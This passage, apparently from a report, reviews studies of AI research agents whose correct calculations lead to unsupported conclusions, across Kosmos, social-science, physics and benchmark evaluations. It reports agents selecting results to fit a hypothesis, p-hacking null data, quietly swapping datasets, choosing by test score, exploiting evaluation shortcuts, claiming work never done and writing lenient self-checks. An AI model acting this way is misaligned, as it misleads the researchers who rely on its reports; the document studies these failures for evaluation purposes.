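The machine learning cases above show how a correct number can lead to a wrong conclusion, but not how often AI systems make that mistake. Measuring this requires scoring an agent's calculations and its interpretive claims separately, but evaluations of research agents usually give a single score for the final answer. Four small studies from 2025 and 2026 score the two separately, at least in part. Their material comes from the natural and social sciences, not machine learning.

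### Accuracy by kind of statement

Kosmos is a research agent from Edison Scientific. A scientist gives it a dataset and a broad objective. It then spends up to 12 hours analysing the data, reading the literature and forming hypotheses, and writes reports on its findings. In an average run, it executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. It cites a publication or a code notebook for every statement in its reports.

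Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, took 102 statements from three reports and sorted them by origin: a data analysis, the scientific literature, or an interpretation that combined the two. Expert scientists then tried to confirm each statement with their own analysis or literature search, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. They supported 79.4% of the statements overall. Only one set of whole numbers fits the published percentages and adds up to 102:

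| Origin of the statement | Supported | Share | 95% interval (Wilson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74% to 92% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64% to 92% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36% to 77% |

If the statements were independent, a gap as wide as the one between data analysis and interpretation would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But they come from only three reports, and several may build on the same analysis, so the real uncertainty is larger. The gap probably exists, but 19 statements are too few to tell whether it is closer to 5 points or 50.

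Like the other statements, the 19 interpretive ones had citations that led to a notebook or a paper, but the experts rejected eight of them.

Mitchener and colleagues suggest that Kosmos treats statistically significant results as scientifically valuable. That can't fully explain the low accuracy, because a statement with little scientific value can still be true. They also report that evaluators found its claims too strong, which fits better.

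One of their own demonstrations contains such a claim. Kosmos received measurements of small molecules in the brains of mice, some of them in a cooled state that protects the brain from injury. Its estimates of how cooling changed the 15 leading molecules were almost identical to those of the human team that had collected the data (R² = 0.998). Like that team, it concluded that the cooled brains were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Kosmos also ruled out that the brains were making new nucleotides, because the amounts of finished product did not correlate with the amounts of raw material. But the measurements covered only how much of each molecule was present at one moment, and telling recycling from new production requires measuring how fast each process runs. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the conclusion is not definitive.

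The evaluation has some weaknesses. The company that built Kosmos chose the three reports, which it called representative. When an expert was unsure because a statement was unclear, the team clarified the statement and asked again, which may have helped Kosmos a little. Experts also disagree more about interpretation than about arithmetic, so some of the eight rejections may reflect a difference of opinion. When Anthropic built a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, it looked for pairs on which researchers agreed, but still estimated that human researchers would match the benchmark's labels only 77% of the time. Judging proposals is a different task from judging findings, but probably no one could get a perfect score on interpretive statements. Without a matching set of statements from human-written papers, it is hard to say how bad 57.9% is.

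### Associations that random genes reproduce

Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, independently audited three hypotheses that Kosmos had proposed from public datasets in radiation biology. They rebuilt the analysis behind each hypothesis, then repeated it thousands of times with random genes in place of the ones Kosmos named. This is a null model, which shows what the same calculation gives when the choice of genes means nothing. If many random genes do as well as the ones Kosmos named, the association is unremarkable, even if the calculation is correct.

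One hypothesis named two genes, so the audit covers four claims:

| Claim | Rebuilt result | Random versions at least as strong | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity of five DNA damage response genes predicts how strongly cells react to radiation (4 cell lines) | Rank correlation −0.40 | 75.6% | Refuted |
| Activity of the gene OGT predicts how far radiation suppresses one group of genes (16 cell lines) | Correlation 0.23 | 34.1% | Not supported |
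| Activity of the gene CDO1 predicts how far radiation switches on another group (16 cell lines) | Correlation 0.70 | 0.39% | Supported |
| A 12-gene score predicts the return of prostate cancer (248 patients) | Concordance 0.613; hazard ratio 2.46 | 1.66%; 37.4% | Ambiguous |

These data could not have supported the refuted claim. A rank correlation compares two orderings, and four cell lines can be ordered in only 24 ways. Of these, 18 (75%) give a correlation of at least 0.4 in either direction, almost exactly the share found with the random gene sets. Two of the 24 give a perfect correlation, positive or negative, so even a perfect result would have had an 8% probability of arising by chance, above the usual 5% threshold.

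The prostate cancer score is a better example of a correct calculation that means less than it seems to. The risk of recurrence rises about two and a half times with each unit of the score (the hazard ratio), and the ordinary significance test gives p = 0.007. But 37% of the random 12-gene scores had an effect at least as large. The activity of many genes in tumours follows how fast the cells are dividing, so a dozen arbitrary genes will often predict recurrence too. The ordinary test only rules out a score with no association at all, so its p-value, though correct, is no reason to think that these 12 genes are special.

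The score did better on concordance, the share of patient pairs in which it ranks the patient who relapses sooner as higher risk. Guessing gives 0.5. The score reached 0.613, which only 1.66% of random scores matched. The two results may differ because a hazard ratio depends on the scale of the score. A set of genes whose average hardly varies between patients can have a large hazard ratio per unit and still predict little. Nusrat and Nusrat consider the signature a plausible but uncertain result.

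Their one clear success also needs some caution. The random-gene test assumes that CDO1 was chosen in advance, but Kosmos picked it while analysing the same 16 cell lines. In the test, 39 of the 10,000 random genes (0.39%) did as well as CDO1. If Kosmos searched thousands of genes for a good predictor, it would probably have found one that strong whether or not the gene had anything to do with radiation. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that they tested the claims on the data that had suggested them, so new cell lines are needed to settle whether the CDO1 result holds.

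Three hypotheses from one field are too few to estimate an error rate, and no human-proposed hypotheses went through the same test. Random genes are also a crude comparison, because genes in the same pathway tend to act together.

### Verdicts that move while the estimates stay put

Social scientists often have dozens of estimates, from models with different samples and control variables, and they need a rule for drawing a conclusion from them. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) tested whether an instruction could change an agent's conclusion without changing its estimates.

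Two agents, Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, analyzed international survey data that 73 human teams had already used to test the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social policies. Both were capable analysts and, given the original study's code, reproduced its 72 published coefficients. Each agent then did the full analysis 20 times from a neutral prompt and 20 times with an instruction to explore defensible approaches and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis".

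In 2 of 20 runs with the neutral prompt and 18 of 20 with the instruction, Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis. The average share of its estimates that were negative and statistically significant, as the hypothesis predicts, rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, a change that could be due to chance. Nearly three-quarters of the estimates therefore still did not support the conclusion that almost every run reached with the instruction. Codex changed much less, with supporting verdicts rising from 3 to 5 and the share of significant negative estimates from 23.4% to 24.7%.

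The agents were instructed to select, so 18 out of 20 measures how often Claude Code followed that instruction, not how often it misreads its results without it. Without the instruction, both agents declared the hypothesis supported about as often as human teams, 8 of 72 of which had done so. When the prompt only described the agent as a social scientist who believed the hypothesis, Claude Code's supporting verdicts rose from 2 to 5 and Codex's from 3 to 4, but neither change is distinguishable from chance.

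Claude Code reached the opposite verdict from nearly the same estimates. Alizadeh and colleagues read its plans and conclusions and attribute the change mainly to missing decision rules. With the neutral prompt, 11 of the 20 plans stated in advance what would count as support, for instance that at least four of six coefficients must be negative and significant. With the instruction, only 8 did. The number of conclusions that quoted such a rule fell from 10 to 2. Of the 12 runs without a rule, at least 10 found support.

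That accounts for only part of the change. Since 18 runs in total supported the hypothesis, at least 6 of the 8 that stated a rule must have supported it, compared with none of the 11 that stated a rule under the neutral prompt. Three runs visibly bent their criteria. In one, the agent acknowledged that its conclusion depended on the choice of summary statistic, then relied on a looser count instead of the test its own main specification required, which was not significant. Stating a rule evidently does not ensure that an agent follows it when the agent writes both the rule and the conclusion under the same instruction.

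Human researchers' conclusions also diverge from their estimates. Breznau and colleagues, who ran the original exercise with 73 teams, found that the share of supportive results explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions. But nobody told those teams to favour the hypothesis, so there is no human figure to compare with Claude Code's 18.

Newer agents can reach wrong conclusions even without being told which hypothesis to favour. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". An agent that fixed a single test in advance would get a significant result about 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported one 54% of the time, and GPT-6.1-Sol 88%. Each p-value may be correct for the chosen test, but it is a mistake to read it as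 if the agent had chosen that test before seeing the data. Some agents corrected their p-values for the number of analyses they had tried, but this did not solve the problem because the data had also influenced which analyses they tried.

Gunsilius and colleagues also went back to the immigration data, where GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its own search. But when they reran it on subsamples of the data, it settled on its original analysis 2.42 times as often when that analysis came out significant. This can be consistent with the stable estimates in the Alizadeh experiment, because Alizadeh and colleagues counted every model that an agent ran, while Gunsilius and colleagues looked at the one it chose to report. An agent can run a fair mix of models and still choose unfairly which one to report. The behaviour also varies a good deal. When asked for the most statistically compelling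 result in a classic minimum-wage dataset, Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same specification.

### Explanations that the agent's own data contradict

An agent can also report a correct result and give the wrong reason for it. In *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Steven Young Eulig, a physicist at Harvard, looked for such cases.

His agents worked with a simulation of a light detector buried in ice. A muon or an electron passes 10 to 25 metres away, and the detector records when each resulting photon arrives. The agents had to find out whether arrival times can distinguish the two particles. One measure that works is the share of photons arriving within about a nanosecond of the first. A muon flies straight and gives off light at a fixed angle, so the light from one short stretch of its track reaches the detector almost together. An electron sets off a compact shower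 of particles, whose light arrives over about 10 nanoseconds.

Eulig ran 28 episodes, 20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 8 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. The prompts ranged from an open question to a full description of the measure that works. He then looked for episodes in which rerunning the agent's method on its own data reproduced the result at the distances offered as evidence, but the agent's explanation contradicted that data or extended to conditions the data did not support. Seven episodes qualified, four with Opus and three with Gemini. That is a third of the 21 that could have qualified, because the other seven gave no explanation for their final measure.

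The prompt in episode 19 contained a planted falsehood, that electrons produce the larger share of early light. Opus 4.6 computed the share, found the opposite and said so. It then switched to the standard deviation of arrival times, saying that muons have the wider spread. It attributed this to light coming from many points along the muon's track, which it said produces an intrinsic spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds.

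The agent's table gave a muon spread of 6.73 nanoseconds at 10 metres, against 6.52 for electrons. The muon figure is far smaller than the explanation requires, and the two particles are almost equal at the distance where the explanation predicts the biggest difference. The spread did separate them at 20 and 25 metres, so the result itself is still valid. The agent also dismissed the early-light measure as unreliable in direction, although muons had the higher value at every distance in its table: 0.365 against 0.170 at 10 metres, 0.365 against 0.200 at 20, and 0.363 against 0.338 at 25.

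Eulig then checked where the muon's spread comes from. He pooled many runs and removed the latest 5% of photons from each event. At 10 metres, the spread fell from 7.2 to 2.6 nanoseconds. Removing a few late photons would have made little difference if the track's geometry were responsible, so most of the spread comes from such photons, which scattered in the ice or came from secondary particles.

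He proposes a simple test under changed conditions. A checker uses the agent's explanation to predict the direction of a result, such as "muons will have a clearly wider spread than electrons", in a setting that the agent did not use to justify its claim. The checker then looks up the data for that setting or reruns the simulation, and sends the claim to a human reviewer if the prediction fails. For episode 19, the setting is 10 metres, and the prediction fails on numbers that the agent had already printed.

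The test flagged four of the seven cases but missed the other three. In those, Opus 4.6 had measured the share of photons in the first 20% to 25% of each event's own time range, and got 0.92 for electrons against 0.69 for muons at 10 metres. It concluded that electron light has the sharper front. But electron events contained about eight times as many photons, so a few very late ones stretched the time range and put most of the light in its first quarter. With a fixed window of one nanosecond, the same events gave 0.17 for electrons and 0.37 for muons. The agents had disclosed that their measure faded with distance, so trying another distance would not have exposed the error. Eulig caught it by computing the right measure, which requires already knowing what that measure is.

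The four successes also need a caveat. One of the Gemini agents argued that a muon's long track always gives the wider spread, but its own run at 25 metres gave 8.04 nanoseconds for muons and 8.89 for electrons. When Eulig pooled all the runs, the spread at that distance was wider for muons. The test had flagged a faulty explanation because of a fluke in 50 simulated events. It could flag a sound explanation in the same way, so a failed prediction calls for more data before anyone rejects the claim. A successful prediction doesn't confirm an explanation either, because a wrong mechanism can predict correctly at every distance tested.

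Eulig classified the episodes alone and designed the checks afterward. The study shows that the failure occurs in one simulated setting, but not how common it is. No human physicists attempted the same task.

### Whether newer models judge results better

These failure rates are out of date and probably too high for current systems, because Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 have all had successors and Kosmos dates from 2025. A more recent benchmark includes a human comparison, which most of these studies lack.

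*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI models choose machine learning experiments. The model under test decides what to try and draws conclusions from the outcome, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, does the programming. Each of the eight tasks, such as selecting training data or modelling human preferences, has a limit of 40 hours on one high-end chip. Human experts, 24 in all and at least two per task, worked with the same coding agent under the same limits. The best human attempt at each task set the standard.

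A model's score is the computing time the best expert needed to reach a given result, divided by the time the model needed. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model needed 20, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% interval, 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost per run. The frontier score has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

This is good evidence that the best models now decide what to try next at least as efficiently as strong researchers when they have a fast and reliable measure of their progress. It is weaker evidence about how well they interpret experiments. TasteVal grades only the final result, not the explanation, so a model that misunderstands why an experiment worked scores lower only if the misunderstanding leads it to a worse experiment later.

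From reading the transcripts, Jaffe and Sherburn found that the models were still worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was significant. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much the score varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. Without such repeats, the best of 20 runs can pass for a real gain when it was only lucky. This does limited harm in TasteVal, because the scoring has little noise and a separate test set decides the final result.

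Jaffe and Sherburn also withheld the scoring method in four of the tasks, so the model had to work out what a good result looked like. Claude Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts never attempted the harder version. Still, the drop is in the expected direction, and researchers with an open question seldom have an answer key to check against.

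The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own everyday work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an October round of 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% of the marks. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the two in its title, which had just come out and lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Two Claude models analysed a data centre about as well as a contractor would, but no model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task.

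That standard is one employer's expectation, not the measured performance of people doing the same tasks under the same conditions, so the result does not show how often Epoch's own staff would fall short. But the weaknesses Hong describes are not mainly in calculation. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which makes them poorly suited to checking their own conclusions.

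## Complete research papers written by AI agents, judged from code to conclusion

Writing a whole paper takes more judgement than analysing one dataset. The agent has to choose which ideas to test, decide when it has enough evidence and build an argument from dozens of results. Few readers know a research question well enough to judge all of that. People who have just spent months on the same question are probably best placed to do it, and in one recent experiment they graded the papers.

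### Shadow evaluations

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Each paper's authors then reviewed the agent's answer as if it were a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The papers were not online, so the agent could not look up their findings.

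One question was whether researchers can split a language model's personality into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights. The other concerned models such as TabPFN, which make predictions from tables of data and lose accuracy without warning when new data differ from the examples they were given. The agent had to design an alarm that used a model's internal workings to detect this loss.

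Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model credits, rented graphics processors and full web access. They did all the research engineering without help, including fixing broken machines, running hundreds of experiments and writing code to reproduce every result in their papers. People stepped in only to patch a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer prose. The evaluators searched the logs and code and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case before the final draft.

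Papers like these would probably pass most component checks. The original authors rejected both:

| Criterion | Personality paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |

On quality, the reviewers complained that the agents had chosen data and experiments without good reason and had drawn conclusions that did not follow from the evidence.

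The TabPFN paper is the clearest example of sound measurements leading to an unsupported conclusion. Within 14 hours, the agent ruled out all six approaches it considered, mostly using data with artificial shifts. It then wrote a paper arguing that signals from inside the model offer no advantage over methods that look only at its predictions. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this step "a huge leap" and a kind of "proof by example". He did not dispute the measurements, and said that in his own experience those particular signals don't work. But the agent's conclusion covered every signal that anyone might extract from the model, because it assumed that the few it had tried were representative.

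The experiments were also underpowered, meaning too small to reliably detect a real effect. Suppose the regulariser from the earlier example really added 0.3 points of accuracy, and an agent compared five training runs with it against five without. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points between runs, the difference would be statistically significant only about 16% of the time. In the other 84% of cases, an agent that wrote "the regulariser has no effect" would be reporting its numbers correctly but drawing the wrong conclusion.

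The TabPFN agent also proposed its own alarm, based only on the model's predictions. On artificial shifts, the alarm beat two published methods, scoring 0.76, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. On real shifts its score fell to 0.60, and the paper did not compare it with the published methods there.

In the personality paper, the agent trained models on text typical of a trait, such as cheerfulness or caution, and then measured the trait mainly by counting words from a list associated with it. The reviewer, David Africa, called this "a weak and potentially circular measure". A model can pick up the vocabulary of caution without becoming more cautious. Africa did find one result significant. Training a model narrowly on harmful answers can make it behave badly in general, but the agent found that training only on the style of such answers did not. Africa suspected that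 this negative result was largely due to the small datasets.

### Criticism and caveats

A separate AI reviewer, which saw only the finished PDF, repeatedly warned the agents about problems in their drafts. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, it never recommended acceptance. Its comments on the final drafts raised many of the objections that human reviewers later made. For the TabPFN paper, it objected that a null result over six hand-designed statistics "does not establish no advantage", which is almost exactly Nguyen's point.

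The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding qualifications, though they also ran some new experiments. After a score of 3 out of 10, the personality agent ran stronger tests that the reviewer had demanded, and a fair comparison with a rival method later overturned its main claim. But neither agent started over with a different approach, although both finished with more than half of their model credits unspent. Africa observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

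Caveats make a paper more honest, and Nguyen praised the TabPFN paper for documenting its limitations so thoroughly. He still gave it the lowest possible score because caveats can't replace the missing experiment. They can also make a paper harder to judge. Africa found the other paper so heavily hedged that he often couldn't tell what the agent had done or found.

Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have matched the AI reviewer's seemingly impressive record. The AI reviewer's verdicts were mostly "weak reject", milder than those of the human reviewers. It also listed the fatal problems among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important.

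Twelve of the study's collaborators predicted the outcome before seeing any results. Of the eleven who answered the question about specific problems, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve, and seven expected selective reporting. The agents resolved all but one of the technical errors, and according to the logs, they abandoned attractive claims in favour of negative results. (Africa partly disagreed because he thought the personality results came from choices made after the fact.) Most of the collaborators also correctly expected that a failing paper would fail for lack of creativity and judgement.

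Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol and Codex, OpenAI's agent software. This agent found and used a real dataset with shifted data, which was an improvement. But it spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the one it chose. It too ended with a negative result from underpowered experiments. Kirgis and colleagues give no scores from the original authors for the resulting paper, so the repeat supports their account of why agents fail more than it supports the grades.

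Two papers are far too few to estimate how often agents fail, and newer models have replaced both models tested. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. In a side comment, Africa complained that the agent's paper missed the point of his own, a complaint that a blind reviewer could not have made. The reviewers also co-authored the evaluation, and some of its core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed. Still, the central objections, such as that six failed signals don't rule out a seventh that works, do not depend on who wrote the papers.

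Collecting many more cases would take a lot of work. Members of the team spent more than a hundred hours on the agents' logs alone, according to their AI as Normal Technology essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

### The AI Scientist and blind peer review

Before shadow evaluations, the usual test of complete papers was blind review, which removes the bias against AI authors. The best-known case is AI Scientist-v2, a system from the company Sakana AI. In 2025, three of its papers entered double-blind review at a workshop of ICLR, another leading machine learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the system's developers withdrew it, as agreed beforehand.

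The workshop acceptance was a milestone for AI-written papers. It shows that such a paper can look acceptable to experts, but it is weak evidence that the paper's conclusions were sound. Conference reviewers have only a few hours for each paper, and they often disagree. As Kirgis and colleagues recount, NeurIPS twice had two committees review the same submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round.

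Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested AI Scientist-v2 and another system, Agent Laboratory, for faults that would be hard to see in the finished paper. They invented a task that could not have been in any model's training data, deciding whether a string of coloured shapes satisfies a hidden rule. In one experiment, they secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels, so that even a perfect method would score only about 80% or 70%. A clearly higher score would suggest that the system had used the test labels.

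Neither system peeked at the test data, but both sometimes replaced the supplied data with a smaller subset or with data they had generated themselves, and some of the resulting papers did not mention this. One Agent Laboratory paper reported a score of 71% on a task where the ceiling was 70%. The system had tested its method on only part of the data, and a score on a small enough sample can exceed the ceiling by luck.

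In another experiment, Luo and colleagues tested how the systems chose which results to report. They took five research attempts that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data, then reversed the test scores so that the attempt with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. Both systems favoured attempts with high test scores, even when the training and validation results were poor. The reversal should have made no difference, because a researcher is supposed to choose a method before looking at its test score. Choosing by test score inflates the reported score in the same way as publishing the best of 20 runs.

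AI Scientist-v2 also tended to choose easy tests when it could see the best previous score on each dataset. It chose from 20 datasets in five levels of difficulty, without being told the levels. With the scores visible, 47% of its choices came from the easiest level, compared with 18% without them. Good scores on easy datasets can make a method look better than it is.

Luo and colleagues then had a language model look for these faults. It was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, little better than chance, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. Current models would probably do better, but no reader, human or AI, can reliably spot an undisclosed change of dataset in a paper that describes the original one.

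### Choosing the best run

An agent can repeat a study at little cost, so its users can run it many times and report only the most successful attempt. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) suggests how much this matters. Its main results come from single runs of an agent on scientific machine learning problems, but for six of the problems, the researchers ran the agent, built on Claude Opus 4.6, three more times.

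Most gains from routine engineering recurred in every run. On the Mars-Bench benchmark, for example, the agent made a large improvement in all four runs, mainly by switching to a stronger underlying network. On another benchmark, PFDelta, the gain depended on a non-obvious change to what the model was trained to minimise, and the agent thought of this change in only two of the four runs.

Whether reporting only the best run is misleading depends on the claim. If the change to PFDelta works on fresh data, it works regardless of how many attempts the agent needed to find it. But if the claim is that the agent can make such discoveries, reporting only the best run is misleading, because readers would not know that half of the attempts missed the change. A stable gain can also mislead. The improvement on Mars-Bench is real, but a paper that credited it to a new scientific idea would have to show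 that the stronger network could not have produced the gain by itself.

Choosing the solution with the highest score can also favour cheating. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined 252 solutions, each the best of three for one combination of model and task. Of these, 16 exploited a shortcut in the evaluation, and only three contained a novel approach. Most of the others combined established techniques.

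### Into the Unknown

Most of the evidence so far concerns machine learning and covers either a few papers or a few specific faults. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers more papers and more fields. Ten scientists, nearly all of whom work or have worked at US national laboratories, proposed unpublished follow-ups to their own work and set the conditions that a successful paper would have to meet. Their 15 problems came from fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Nine agents each attempted every problem, with no time limit and up to five rounds of work, and together wrote 135 papers. They could read all the conditions before they started.

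An AI judge graded each paper on three sets of conditions:

| Conditions | Papers that met all of them |
|---|---|
| Integrity: the paper is truthful about what the agent did and found | 21 of 135 |
| Completeness: the paper, code and records include everything required | 1 of 135 |
| Sufficiency: the work reaches the scientist's standard for success | 0 of 135 |

All 21 papers that passed the integrity check came from three agents: 11 from GPT-6-Astra, 6 from GPT-5.6-Sol and 4 from Claude Opus 5.5. The other 114 failed mostly for basic reasons. In 90 papers the text did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the records, and in 68 the agent claimed to have done work it had not done. Many papers had more than one of these faults. The judge flagged misleading comparisons or conclusions in only 21 of the failing papers. The conclusions of the rest may still be unsound,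 because a reader has no reason to ask whether a result supports the conclusion when the experiment never took place.

The grading was strict, since a paper failed a whole set of conditions if it failed one item. But near misses don't explain most of the integrity failures. If a paper had needed to satisfy only 90% of the items, 31 would have passed, still all from the same three agents. The completeness result is easier to discount. Nearly all the papers lacked some required file or record, such as a timestamped plan or a training log, but a paper can be scientifically sound without one.

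The sufficiency result also calls for caution, because these are open problems and some may have no solution that meets the scientist's targets. An honest negative result could then fail through no fault of the agent. Nobody gave human researchers the same problems, so we can't tell how many of the conditions a good team would have met. However, the judge found more papers with inadequate analysis or explanation (104) than papers that missed a required target (83).

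Some papers that passed the integrity check also had inadequate analysis or explanation. Eight of GPT-6-Astra's 15 papers had this problem, but only four failed the integrity check, so at least four of the 11 that passed must have had it. As agents get better at reporting what they did, more of their papers will probably pass the check and still have this problem.

Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 attempts to find out what had gone wrong. In 58 of them, the agent had been too lenient in checking its own work. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four kinds of model at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that every experiment had finished, but based it on the launch script rather than the original plan. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete even though four planned experiments were missing, and the agent kept relying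 on it in later reviews.

In another attempt, GPT-5.6-Sol developed a new way to model the forces between atoms. The method beat the established one when the agent held back a fifth of the data for testing, but did worse when fitted to all the data and on all three additional metals the task required. The agent acknowledged these failures, wrote the paper around them and confirmed that its records were complete. In the shadow evaluations, the agents also reported their disappointing results honestly and did not go back to find a better approach. The same thing happened in 34 of the 64 attempts.

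### The AI judge

Developers have often relied on AI reviewers to grade AI-written papers. Lee and colleagues cite the AI Scientist team's 2026 article in *Nature* as an example. But *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that human reviewers found fabricated or unsupported claims in manuscripts that had passed automated review. Lee and colleagues tried to make the judge's job easier by asking it many specific questions, based on the scientists' conditions, instead of asking whether a paper was good.

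To test the judge, the scientists read AI-written papers on their own problems without knowing which agent had written them. The judge agreed with all 41 of their comments on whether a paper had achieved its goal, but it did less well on broader questions. Of the 133 major weaknesses the scientists named, the judge's questions covered 125, and the judge agreed with the scientists on 104. Of their 73 criticisms of scientific quality and impact, the questions covered 55, and the judge agreed on 35, just under half.

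One scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier research without explaining how it had motivated the new method. The judge had given the same paper full credit for engaging with the literature because it compared its method with several others by name. The scientist did not deny that the comparisons were there, but the paper gave no argument connecting them to the design of the method.

The judge was GPT-6-Astra, the model behind the highest-scoring agent, so it may have favoured its own papers. The comparison with the scientists can't show whether it did, because they read only papers from Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol. GPT-6-Astra graded each paper four times, which reduces random errors but not a consistent preference. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found misattributed numbers in submissions to this benchmark, and some of the 21 papers that received a passing grade for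 integrity may contain such errors.

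## How far a passed check should raise belief in a conclusion

Suppose an independent rerun reproduces every number in an AI-written paper. This gives a reader two good reasons to trust the paper's conclusion more. The conclusion may depend on the numbers, and an author who gets the code right may also reason carefully. Both reasons produce earned spillover, and simple probability shows how much. Neither reason justifies inferring that every claim in the paper has more support because the paper as a whole does.

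The probabilities below are illustrative unless they come from a named study. The illustrative ones show how the calculation works and don't measure any particular AI system's performance.

### Support through the number

The regulariser paper concludes that its penalty raises accuracy by making features less redundant. That conclusion holds only if the reported gain is correct and the inference from the gain to the explanation is sound. Suppose the gain is correct with probability 0.855, the share of Kosmos's data-analysis statements that experts supported, and that the inference is sound with probability 0.6 if the gain is correct. Before any check, the chance that both hold is 0.855 × 0.6, or about 0.51.

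If a rerun establishes that the number is right, the probability that it is right rises from 0.855 to 1, and the probability that both the number and the inference hold rises from about 0.51 to 0.60. Further reruns can't raise it any higher, because they don't test the inference. A reader who then gives the conclusion a probability of 0.80 has raised it by about 0.29, but the rerun justifies only about 0.09 of that increase.

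Few checks can show for certain whether a number is right. Suppose that right numbers always pass but that 90% of wrong ones pass too, which is roughly the rate at which the crude log search accepted unsupported numbers in Alfaqeeh and colleagues' samples. A pass then raises the chance that the number and the conclusion are both right only from 0.513 to 0.521. If the check passed only 10% of wrong numbers, a pass would raise that chance to 0.590.

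An explanation can be true even if the experiment offered for it went wrong, but the calculation also assumes that a wrong number makes the explanation false. If the explanation had a 0.3 chance of being true despite a wrong number, belief in it would start at about 0.56 and still end at 0.60, so passing the check would raise belief by only half as much.

### Why support for the whole does not reach each part

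Philosophers of science call the faulty step the problem of tacking by conjunction, or irrelevant conjunction. Hempel (1945), in *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (II.)*, looked for conditions that any definition of confirmation should meet. One was that an observation confirms whatever logically follows from it. Another, the special consequence condition, was that evidence for a hypothesis is also evidence for everything the hypothesis implies. He then considered adding the converse, that evidence for a hypothesis is also evidence for any stronger hypothesis that implies it.

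Each condition sounds reasonable, but together they let an observation confirm an unrelated claim. Observing that an object is a raven confirms "this is a raven". Under the converse condition, it also confirms the stronger claim "this is a raven, and Hooke's law holds". Under the special consequence condition, it therefore confirms Hooke's law, which is about how far springs stretch. The same steps lead from a rerun to an explanation. The rerun confirms that the gain is real, so it also confirms that the gain is real and lower redundancy caused it, and therefore that lower redundancy caused it, even though nobody examined redundancy.

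Hempel's remedy was to reject the converse condition. He granted that scientists often count evidence for a narrow law as evidence for a broader one, as when measurements that support Galileo's law of falling bodies also support Newton's law of gravitation. But Galileo's law is Newton's law applied to objects near the Earth. Some interpretive claims also include their results as particular cases. For example, the regulariser result is one case of the claim "Penalising redundancy helps image classifiers", so confirming the result supports the general claim a little, though one network is a small sample. The explanation is not a generalisation of the accuracy figure, so confirming the figure doesn't support the explanation on those grounds.

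Most philosophers who work with probabilities now say that evidence confirms a hypothesis when it raises the hypothesis's probability. On that definition the whole really does gain, and the mistake lies in passing the gain down to the parts. Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004), in *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence*, work out how much the whole gains. Let H be the claim that the evidence bears on and X the claim tacked on to it. If the evidence is just as likely given H and X together as given H alone, then

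rise for "H and X" = P(X given H) × rise for H

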